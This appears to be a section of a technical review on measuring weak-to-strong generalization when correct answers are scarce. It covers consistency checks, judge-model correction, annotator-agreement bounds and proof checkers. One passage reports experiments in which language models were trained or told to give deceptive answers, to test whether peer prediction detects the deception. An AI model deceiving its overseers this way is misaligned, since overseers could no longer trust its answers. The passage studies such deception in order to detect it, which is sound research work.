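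*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to models that output probabilities. The extension covers cross-entropy, a standard training loss that penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. With this loss, the ceiling is the uncertainty inherent in the task, which researchers would also have to know.

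The extension's guarantee doesn't apply to ordinary training on weak labels. It requires the student to be a weighted mixture of many classifiers built on the same features, because ordinary classifiers do not form a convex set. The student must also be trained to minimise a measure of disagreement that runs in the opposite direction from the usual one.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tried this with GPT-2 supervising three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets, and AlexNet supervising two stronger models on images. Larger misfits went with lower losses, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. One significant reason was that even students trained on correct labels made errors, so the truth lay outside the set of functions they could learn. When the researchers treated the predictions of the best such student as the truth, misfit matched gain more closely. This substitution satisfies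 the theorem's assumption, but it requires a student trained on correct labels, which would not exist in the target setting.

They also warn that the guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose a supervisor assigns probabilities of 51% and 1% to the correct answers to two yes-or-no questions, and the student assigns 49% and 40%. The student's average cross-entropy is much lower (0.81 instead of 2.64) because it avoids a confident mistake, but it gets both questions wrong, while the supervisor gets one right.

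Later theoretical results relax the conditions but still depend on the correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the requirements that the student's functions form a convex set and include the true function, but its bound has an extra term that depends on the correct answers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) considers supervisors that a student trained on correct labels would beat. Even then, supervisor errors of the same size can make a student trained on the supervisor's labels better or worse than the supervisor on average, depending on how those errors line up with the functions the student can learn.

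### Contradictions between a model's answers

Misfit compares two models, but a team can also check one model's answers to related questions for contradictions. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 70% chance of not happening, at least one figure is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal judgments. Each check uses related questions whose correct answers must also be related in a known way. For example, rotating a chess position with no pawns and no castling rights cannot change who is winning, so any large change in a model's evaluation is an error.

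The main chess program tested, Leela Chess Zero, plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Among 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then lowered the estimate to 0% after Black made that move. Even an amateur can recognise these errors in individual judgments.

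The language models were far less consistent. The table shows how often their forecasts broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
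| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it gave the most weight changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

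The number of contradictions found depends on how one searches for them. In the chess experiments, a search targeting inconsistent positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. The violation rate therefore does not estimate how often the model is wrong. Fluri and colleagues also stress that finding no contradictions does not show that a model is correct.

For yes-or-no questions, the rate at which a model contradicts itself sets exact limits on its possible accuracy. Suppose a model answers many questions and the opposite of each, and contradicts itself on 10% of the pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one right answer. In every other pair, the answers are both right or both wrong, so the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. More contradictions narrow this range, from 0% to 100% for a model that never contradicts itself down to exactly 50%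 for one that always does.

Every such range includes 50%, so a supervisor's and a student's ranges always overlap. Checks of this kind can put an upper limit on the floor or on the method's result, but they cannot show that the result is above the floor.

When forecasts contradict each other, making them consistent guarantees a small gain in accuracy, by the same geometry as the misfit theorem. The usual measure of forecasting error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Consistent sets of forecasts form a convex set that includes the true outcome, so replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones always lowers the Brier score.

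For example, forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite become 45% and 55%. The average squared error over the two questions falls by 0.0025 whether or not the event happens. But if the event happens, its forecast has moved in the wrong direction, from 50% to 45%. The guarantee covers only the average over both questions, but people usually care about one of them.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

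Consistency could still be a useful indicator if accurate models happen to be more consistent. Forecasting is a good place to test this because the answers eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built on eight language models. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. All had already resolved, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores.

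The measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. The table shows the correlation between this measure and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent models were more accurate.

| Measure | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Either event happens" compared with each event alone | 0.14 | −0.24 |
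| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Some checks predicted accuracy well, while others failed to predict it or predicted it in the wrong direction. The simplest check, on an event and its opposite, worked on one set of questions, but on the other set models that did better on the check tended to be less accurate. A team without outcomes would not have known which checks to trust. The combined checks predicted accuracy slightly better than the model's error rate on MMLU exam questions did. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

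They also tested whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. Their program took forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, generated related questions and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program had corrected for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. This result matters more than the correlations for judging an alignment method, because a method may change a model's consistency directly. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

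A model that knows nothing can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question, as Paleka and colleagues point out. A larger set of checks rules out this strategy, but not every bad forecaster. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing all the logical relations among a set of events at once, using a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Under this theorem, a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning consistent with the laws of probability, exactly when it allows no Dutch book, which is a combination of bets against it that guarantees a profit.

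*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used this test on 15 models, asking them for the probabilities that a stock's next return would land in various ranges. One set of answers gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader could exploit the difference for a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

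More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score. This could help a team rank models, but a gap-closed score also depends on how far apart they are. The least coherent model offered almost a hundred times as much guaranteed profit as the most coherent one, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A team that halved the profit would therefore know very little about how much the forecasting error had fallen. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also multiply the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

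Even the accuracy figures used to test these methods may be unreliable. Andrews and Sarkar tested some models whose training data extended past the forecast dates and so might have included the outcomes. Paleka et al. (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that many forms of such leakage make past forecasting results hard to trust.

### Predicting one model's answers from another's

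Economists designed peer prediction to reward people for honest answers that nobody could check. It assumes that an informative answer should help predict what other informed people will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

To score model A, the method uses another participant, B, and a third model that acts as the predictor. The predictor estimates the probability of B's answer from the question alone, and again after seeing A's answer. A's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

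$$\text{score of A} = \log P(\text{B's answer} \mid \text{A's answer}) - \log P(\text{B's answer})$$

If A's answer raises the probability from 50% to 80%, A scores 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 20%, A scores −0.92. The method repeats this for all pairs of participants and averages the results. Unlike a judge model, the predictor does not need to assess whether an answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by misreporting its answer if the other participants and the predictor are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. With an honest and accurate predictor, the expected score is the mutual information between two models' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. A model cannot increase this information by changing its answer after arriving at it.

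The theorem requires all participants and predictors to share the same beliefs about how the answers are distributed. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ somewhat, provided they come from a common population, but it needs many participants and predictors. If the theorem's two limits on variation both equal 1 and the questions have four options, guaranteeing honesty to within 0.1 units of score with 95% probability takes about 1,500 of each. The main training experiment used four participants and one predictor, too few for this guarantee, so the evidence for its success has to come from the measured results.

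In that experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a 135-million-parameter predictor. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model. The result amounts to a gap-closed score with the deceptive model as the floor and the original model as the ceiling. The researchers needed the correct answers to calculate it.

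Surprisingly, peer prediction got better at recognising deception as the gap in ability between the predictor and the participants grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the predictor relies on A. A strong predictor can often work out the answer itself, so A's answer changes little. A weak predictor has to rely on A, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. The pattern has exceptions. For example, a Qwen predictor with 3 billion parameters gave the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the higher score on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance.

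Recognising deception is also easier than recognising mistakes. Another test measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
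| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than judging with small predictors but worse with large ones. That favours peer prediction in the target setting, where the supervisors are weaker than the models. All the correlations are low, partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores within each subject, the correlation with accuracy rose to about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, but it was only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The method therefore seems to work best in subjects where people can already check many of the answers.

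### Models that share mistakes

In the theorem, honesty means reporting the answer a model arrived at, so a model can be honest and wrong. The correct answer doesn't appear in the theorem. Models that share mistakes can therefore get high scores, because shared mistakes make their answers easier to predict from one another.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions honestly, and half of the correct answers are "yes". One model is 90% accurate. The other two are only 60% accurate but always give the same answer, and their errors are independent of the first model's. If the predictor knows exactly how the models' answers are related, the accurate model scores 0.013 on average and the other two score 0.353 each. The weak models score about 27 times as high because each one's answer determines the other's.

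If all three models made independent errors and were right more than half the time, the most accurate one would score highest. Using the scores to rank accuracy requires this independence, although the guarantee of honesty does not. A student trained on its supervisor's labels is unlikely to make errors that are independent of the supervisor's.

Comparing only the supervisor and the student doesn't help measure the gain, because mutual information is symmetrical. With an ideal predictor, both would get the same expected score whether the gain was 12 points or −12. Real predictors can still separate two models, as the deception experiments show, but only because they also use their own imperfect knowledge.

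In the nearest experimental test, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and told some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter predictor worked better, although its results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. Honest mistakes might be less predictable than coordinated lies, but when models are trained on the same faulty labels, the mistaken ones could easily be the majority.

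Even when errors are independent, equal gains in accuracy do not produce equal gains in peer-prediction score. Suppose an ideal predictor scores the running example's supervisor, student and ceiling model by how well each predicts a separate model that is 80% accurate. With balanced answers and independent errors, their scores are 0.007, 0.035 and 0.066. These scores rank the three models correctly, but they give a gap-closed score of 0.47, whereas accuracy gives 0.60. The calculation also needs a ceiling model, which peer prediction cannot supply.

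Qiu and colleagues describe their scores as relative, suitable for deciding whether one model is better than another. To choose a predictor, they recommend trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. The table above shows that a team that chose the 7-billion-parameter predictor because it seemed the most capable would have given higher scores, on average, to wrong answers.

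## Estimates from a few trusted labels or several fallible experts

On many tasks without a full answer key, experts can still judge a few answers reliably or many answers imperfectly. A few hundred trusted labels can be enough to score a test, and researchers have found several ways to get more information from a small set of labels.

### Correcting a judge model

Suppose a judge model marks 10,000 of the student's answers and accepts 74% of them. Experts mark another 200, chosen at random from the same test, and accept 75%. The judge may be biased, and the experts' figure has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 3 points because it comes from only 200 answers. But the judge can also mark the 200 answers the experts marked. If it accepts 77% of those, its acceptance rate is two points higher than the experts', and subtracting two points from 74% gives a corrected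 estimate of 72%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. A more flexible version is

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = E_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(J_{\text{large}} - J_{\text{small}})$$

where *E* is the share of answers the experts accept, *J* is the share the judge accepts, and the subscripts refer to the two samples. With λ = 1, this is 75 + (74 − 77) = 72. The judge liked the small sample better than the large one, so the small sample was probably a little too easy, and the formula lowers the experts' figure accordingly. A smaller λ suits a less reliable judge, and λ = 0 ignores the judge altogether. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's average verdict is the same in both samples apart from chance.

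Correction is worthwhile even with a good judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge whose verdicts are 90% correct can misrank two models whose true accuracies differ by almost 20 points.

They also work out how many trusted labels a judge can save. Even with the best possible estimate, each trusted label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, however many answers the judge marks. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The table applies their formula to the running example's student, whose true accuracy is 72%.

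| Judge | Share of verdicts that are correct | Most that 200 trusted labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones | 91% | 487 labels |
| Is right 70% of the time, independently of the student's errors | 70% | 231 labels |
| The weak supervisor, which accepts an answer if it agrees | 60% | 200 labels |

The weak supervisor agrees with 72% of the student's right answers and 71% of its wrong ones, so its agreement is almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

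The main theorem in Dorner and colleagues' paper explains why only the first judge in the table more than doubles the value of the labels. If a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, then ρ² is at most one half. Each trusted label is then worth at most two, so correction can at most halve the number of labels needed.

Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and a judge gives 10 wrong verdicts on its answers. At best, the judge flags all ten of the model's errors, and its own ten mistakes are all false alarms. Only half of its 20 flags are then correct, and each trusted label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If some of the judge's mistakes are missed errors instead, its flags are even less informative. As both error rates approach zero, the best-case gain approaches a factor of two but never reaches it.

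The theorem covers unbiased estimates of one model's score, made from labels on randomly chosen questions. It does not cover the difference between two models, a gap-closed score, or methods that use outside knowledge about the judge. The limit also loosens when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label could be worth up to four labels used without the judge.

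In practice the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found savings factors above two only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, the factor with GPT-4 as judge was close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for a 70-billion-parameter model that was five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

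The other common correction, described earlier, calculates the true accuracy from the judge's reliability on right and wrong answers. It divides by the difference between two estimated rates, and that difference can be tiny. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used it to estimate the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult images. The judge models had flagged only 1 of the 14 labels that a human annotator considered wrong, barely better than flagging labels at random. The correction gave an estimate of 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%, and the paper reported the human figure instead. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prediction-powered inference and two related methods gave intervals about three times narrower than this correction did. Those intervals were still 27 to 30 points wide on average, more than twice the gain in the running example.

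All these methods correct the judge towards the experts, who may be wrong themselves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that experts' mistakes bias a measured accuracy in the same way as a judge's. Adding more labels from the same experts would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Researchers could correct the bias if they knew the experts' error rates, but measuring those takes questions with a better answer key. The annotator in *Hard or Mislabeled?* accepted 29% of the labels known to be wrong in a control set, but there were only 14 such labels.

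### Labelling only the disagreements

If the aim is to measure the gain rather than either model's accuracy, most randomly chosen labels are wasted. As shown earlier, the gain on yes-or-no questions is *d*(2*p* − 1), where *d* is the disagreement rate and *p* is the share of disagreements on which the student is right, so labels are needed only to estimate *p*.

Suppose that the two models disagree on 20% of the questions and the student is right on 80% of those. The gain is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12 points, and the researchers want a standard error of 2 points. On a randomly chosen question, the difference between the student's mark and the supervisor's is +1 with probability 0.16, −1 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856, so the number of labelled questions required is

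$$n_{\text{random}} = \frac{0.1856}{0.02^2} = 464$$

If they label only disagreements, the estimated gain varies only because the estimate of *p* does, and

$$n_{\text{disputed}} = \frac{4d^2p(1-p)}{0.02^2} = \frac{0.0256}{0.0004} = 64$$

Most of the saving comes from skipping the questions on which the models agree, where the difference is zero whatever the right answer is. About 371 of the 464 random questions would be of this kind, which leaves 93 to label. Measuring *d* on a large unlabelled set instead of on the labelled sample reduces the number from 93 to 64. With only 1,000 unlabelled questions, the standard error would be 2.1 points instead of 2.

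The advantage depends on how often the models disagree and how lopsided the disagreements are. In the running example, the gain is the same, but the models disagree more often (28% of the time) and the student is right in only 71% of those cases, so the two figures become 664 and 160. The factor-of-two limit does not apply to either comparison, because these labels are not a random sample of the test and are used to estimate a difference between two models.

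The disputed questions are probably also the hardest for experts, and labelling errors there have a large effect on the estimate because each one counts a correction as a spoiled answer or the reverse. If experts mislabel 10% of the disagreements in the first example, always in the supervisor's favour, the estimated gain falls from 12 points to 8. If the errors always favour the student, it rises to 16.

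Even a precise estimate of the gain leaves the floor, the supervisor's accuracy, unknown. It depends on how many of the agreed answers are right, which can't be learned from labels on disagreements. Researchers can estimate this by labelling some of the agreed answers too. If 70 of 100 are right, the supervisor's accuracy is about 0.8 × 70% + 4% = 60%, with a standard error of nearly 4 points.

Measuring the ceiling requires a model trained on correct answers, and 64 labels, or even 464, are too few to train one. If such a model existed, researchers could estimate its lead over the student in the same way, by labelling the examples on which the two disagree.

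### When the judge's error rates have known limits

Sometimes a team has a rough idea of a judge's reliability from using it on similar tasks. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines this knowledge with a small set of human labels and a large set of judge verdicts.

Their method estimates a model's failure rate θ together with two properties of the judge. The true positive rate *T* is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate *F* is the share of right answers it flags by mistake. Each human-labelled answer falls into one of four groups, according to whether it is wrong and whether the judge flagged it, and θ, *T* and *F* determine how probable each group is. Each of the other answers is simply flagged or not, and the probability of a flag is

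$$\text{flag rate} = F + (T - F)\,\theta$$

The method searches for the values of θ, *T* and *F* that make all the observed counts most probable, while keeping *T* and *F* within the limits the team has set.

Even without any human labels, the limits on *T* and *F* imply limits on θ. Rearranging the last equation gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flag rate} - F}{T - F}$$

and the largest and smallest values occur at the corners, where *T* and *F* are each at one end of their range. Suppose the judge flags 26% of the student's answers. The team believes that it catches between 75% and 85% of wrong answers and wrongly flags between 3% and 7% of right ones. The failure rate is at most (26 − 3)/(75 − 3) = 31.9% and at least (26 − 7)/(85 − 7) = 24.4%. The student's accuracy is therefore between 68.1% and 75.6%, plus a small allowance for sampling error in the 26%.

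This interval can be useful, but its accuracy depends on the limits. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct, that answers are independent of each other, and that the judge has the same error rates on labelled and unlabelled answers. Applying the same limits to the supervisor, student and ceiling model also requires assuming that the judge is equally reliable on all three. This may not hold, since Fiedler's judges marked Gemma's answers much less reliably than Qwen's.

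Shen and colleagues tested the method with 50 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. When the limits contained the judge's true rates, the method had lower error than prediction-powered inference on simulated data, two tasks on toxic or hateful comments, and a set of chatbot replies labelled for safety. The method did well even with a judge that wrongly flagged 41% of the safe replies. Clipping the prediction-powered estimate to the corner interval helped in the simulations, but less than building the limits into the estimation.

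In those tests, the researchers had centred the limits on rates calculated from the full set of correct labels. They also tried borrowing the rates from another dataset, which is more realistic. In one case, the judge's false positive rate was 12.6% on that dataset and 6.3% on the one they wanted to measure. With narrow limits around the borrowed rates, the method did slightly worse than prediction-powered inference, but wider limits restored its advantage. A team moving from tasks people can check to tasks they can't would have to choose the width without seeing the result.

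### Experts who can only rule answers out

Expertise can also be reliable but narrow. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to calculate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer from that field is correct. A "yes" supplies an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one option, and since the specialist was a random choice, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A model that is right never chooses the excluded option, while a model that is wrong chooses it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the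 excluded option, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a student that avoids the excluded option 90.7% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.907 − 2, or about 72%. Estimating accuracy as precisely as with ordinary labels requires 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy times as many exclusions, where *K* is the number of options. That is 3.8 times as many for this student, and about 12 times as many at the same accuracy with ten options.

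Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard benchmarks and on financial and medical questions, and it recovered the models' accuracy without the full answer key. They also derive ways to combine exclusions with any available ordinary labels. However, the formula multiplies any error in *q* by *K* − 1, so if specialists' wrong exclusions lower *q* by two points on a four-option test, the estimated accuracy falls by six. Someone also has to write a list of options that includes the right answer, which may be the hard part of a superhuman task.

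### Bounds from agreement among people

When no single annotator is reliable, researchers can ask several and measure how often they agree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses agreement to compare people and models against an "oracle", the correct answers that nobody has observed.

They first put an upper limit on human accuracy. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If their chances of being right are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each is at least as likely to be right when the other is, they are both right at least *a*₁*a*₂ of the time. Averaging over all pairs gives

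$$\text{average human accuracy} \le \sqrt{\text{average agreement between annotators}}$$

For example, annotators who agree 81% of the time can't be more than 90% accurate on average. The proof assumes that their successes are independent or positively correlated, which is plausible when easy questions are easy for everyone. Strictly, the average agreement includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which loosens the limit when there are few annotators. Leaving those terms out gives a tighter limit that is only approximate.

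The second bound uses how often the model agrees with the annotators' majority vote as a lower limit on the model's accuracy. It assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. If the lower limit for the model exceeds the upper limit for people, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

To check both conditions, Xu and colleagues generated 100 images of coloured shapes and asked ten people which colour or shape was most common. On average, people were right 83.6% of the time about colours and 54.2% about shapes. When one annotator was right, another's chance of being right rose to 85.0% for colours and 58.6% for shapes, as the first bound requires. When the majority chose the wrong shape, a weak image model was right 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%, so the second condition held too.

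They then applied the bounds to two real language tasks. SST involves classifying the sentiment of film reviews into two or five categories, and SNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| | SST, two categories | SST, five categories | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on average human accuracy | 96.0% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Tighter, approximate limit | 93.9% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
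| Best model's agreement with the human labels | 97.1% | 59.1% | 91.9% |
| Confidence that the model is better | 62% | – | 99.99% |

The confidence figures use the approximate limit and account for the size of the test. SNLI has 10,000 test questions, while the two-category version of SST has 1,821 and only three annotators per question. BERT-large also beat the approximate limit on that version of SST by one point, but the calculated confidence that it was really better was zero.

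If people are the supervisors, these bounds can be used in a gap-closed score, because the upper limit on human accuracy is also an upper limit on the floor. For SNLI, the floor is at most 90.4% and the best model's accuracy is at least 91.9%. If the ceiling is 100%, the model has closed at least 1.5/9.6, or about 16%, of the gap.

### What a shared misconception does to the bounds

The second condition is the fragile one. The difference between a model's true accuracy and its agreement with the majority is

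$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = \text{majority errors corrected} - \text{majority errors copied}$$

where both terms on the right are shares of all questions. The lower bound holds only if the model corrects at least as many of the majority's errors as it copies.

Suppose five annotators all answer 80% of the questions correctly, but three of them share a misconception that makes them wrong on the other 20%. Their average accuracy is 88%. The upper limit calculated from their agreement is 95.1%, which is valid because it is above their average accuracy. One model has learned to copy the majority, including the misconception, while another answers every question correctly.

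| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Above the 95.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the majority | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 80% | No |

The copier passes the test for superhuman performance, although it is less accurate than the average annotator, and the perfect model does not pass. More questions would not help, because with 10,000 of them the reported confidence that the copier is superhuman would exceed 99.99%.

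If all five annotators held the misconception, they would always agree and the upper limit would be 100%, so the test could not certify any model. A misconception produces false certificates when most of the annotators, but not all, hold it. A model trained on human labels is especially likely to copy such a misconception.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for some tasks, for example if annotators collude, and recommend checking them against a small set of true labels. Annotators can also make the same mistakes without colluding. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that labelling errors are structured by human judgement and effort, and come from ambiguous questions and annotators' habits as well as momentary lapses. Replacing the annotators with repeated answers from a judge model would probably be worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement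 Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested seven open models and found strong correlations between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting it examined.

### An interval for the score

Each of these methods gives a range for an accuracy, and ranges for the floor, method and ceiling give a range for the gap-closed score. If the ceiling is certain to be above the floor, the extreme scores again lie at the corners, because raising any one of the three accuracies moves the score in a single direction while the other two stay fixed. If the method is also certain to lie between the floor and the ceiling, the two corners that matter are

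$$\text{lowest score} = \frac{\text{lowest method} - \text{highest floor}}{\text{highest ceiling} - \text{highest floor}} \qquad \text{highest score} = \frac{\text{highest method} - \text{lowest floor}}{\text{lowest ceiling} - \text{lowest floor}}$$

Suppose we estimate from labels that the running example's floor is between 58% and 62% and its method is between 70% and 74%. The ceiling is between 76%, the accuracy a strong model has already reached after training on a limited number of correct answers, and 90%, an estimate of expert accuracy. The score is then at least (70 − 62)/(90 − 62) = 0.29 and at most (74 − 58)/(76 − 58) = 0.89.

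| Uncertain parts | Interval for a true score of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Floor and method, each within 2 points | 0.44 to 0.73 |
| Ceiling, from 76% to 90% | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| All three | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| All three, with a ceiling of up to 100% | 0.21 to 0.89 |

The interval is conservative about the floor and method because it allows for the worst combination of errors in both. If both models are scored on the same questions, labels on the questions where they disagree can rule out some of those combinations. But three separate 95% intervals are only guaranteed to all be right at least 85% of the time, and the range for the ceiling may not have a confidence level, because expert accuracy is often an educated guess.

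Estimating the floor to within two points at 95% confidence takes about 2,300 randomly chosen labels, or at least 1,150 if a judge no more accurate than the supervisor helps. The same labeled questions can be used to measure the student's accuracy. Quadrupling the number of labels would halve the error ranges for the floor and the student's accuracy, but the interval for the gap-closed score would narrow only from 0.29–0.89 to 0.34–0.82. Even unlimited test labels would leave it at 0.40–0.75, because they would not reduce the uncertainty in the ceiling.

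## Superhuman tasks whose answers can be checked, and models with planted secrets

Researchers can get unlimited test labels for some tasks beyond human ability, because a computer can check any answer a model proposes. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so it can check even proofs that no person could find or follow.

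### A proof that people had failed to find

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns polynomials that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the squared change in that number when the bit flips, averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping the first bit changes the value by 0.2, but only in the half of strings where the second bit is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

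According to the conjecture, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however long the string is, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's values and *d* is its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term. If this is true, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

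The computer scientist Scott Aaronson posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he welcomed a 19-page proof by two mathematicians that looked clear and approachable but turned out to be wrong. PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) does not yet understand this proof but believes it because Lean certified it and other experts have read and understood the argument.

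### Which parts of the score a checker supplies

With a checker, researchers can measure both the floor and the method's result. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a small example. Yuen had tried OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an open problem in quantum information theory, and it made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof, which Yuen presumes is correct because someone has reportedly formalised it in Lean. On that one problem, the older model scores 0 and the newer system 1.

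The ceiling is harder to measure. Suppose a team collects 100 open problems. An older model proves 5 of them, the method under study proves 20, and the best system anyone has run proves 40. The ceiling is at least 40, so the gap-closed score is at most 15/35 = 0.43. It is at least 15/95 = 0.16, the score if all 100 problems could be proved. The team could also train a strong model by rewarding it for accepted proofs, much as Kenton and colleagues obtained their ceiling with an answer checker, but a better system might still prove more.

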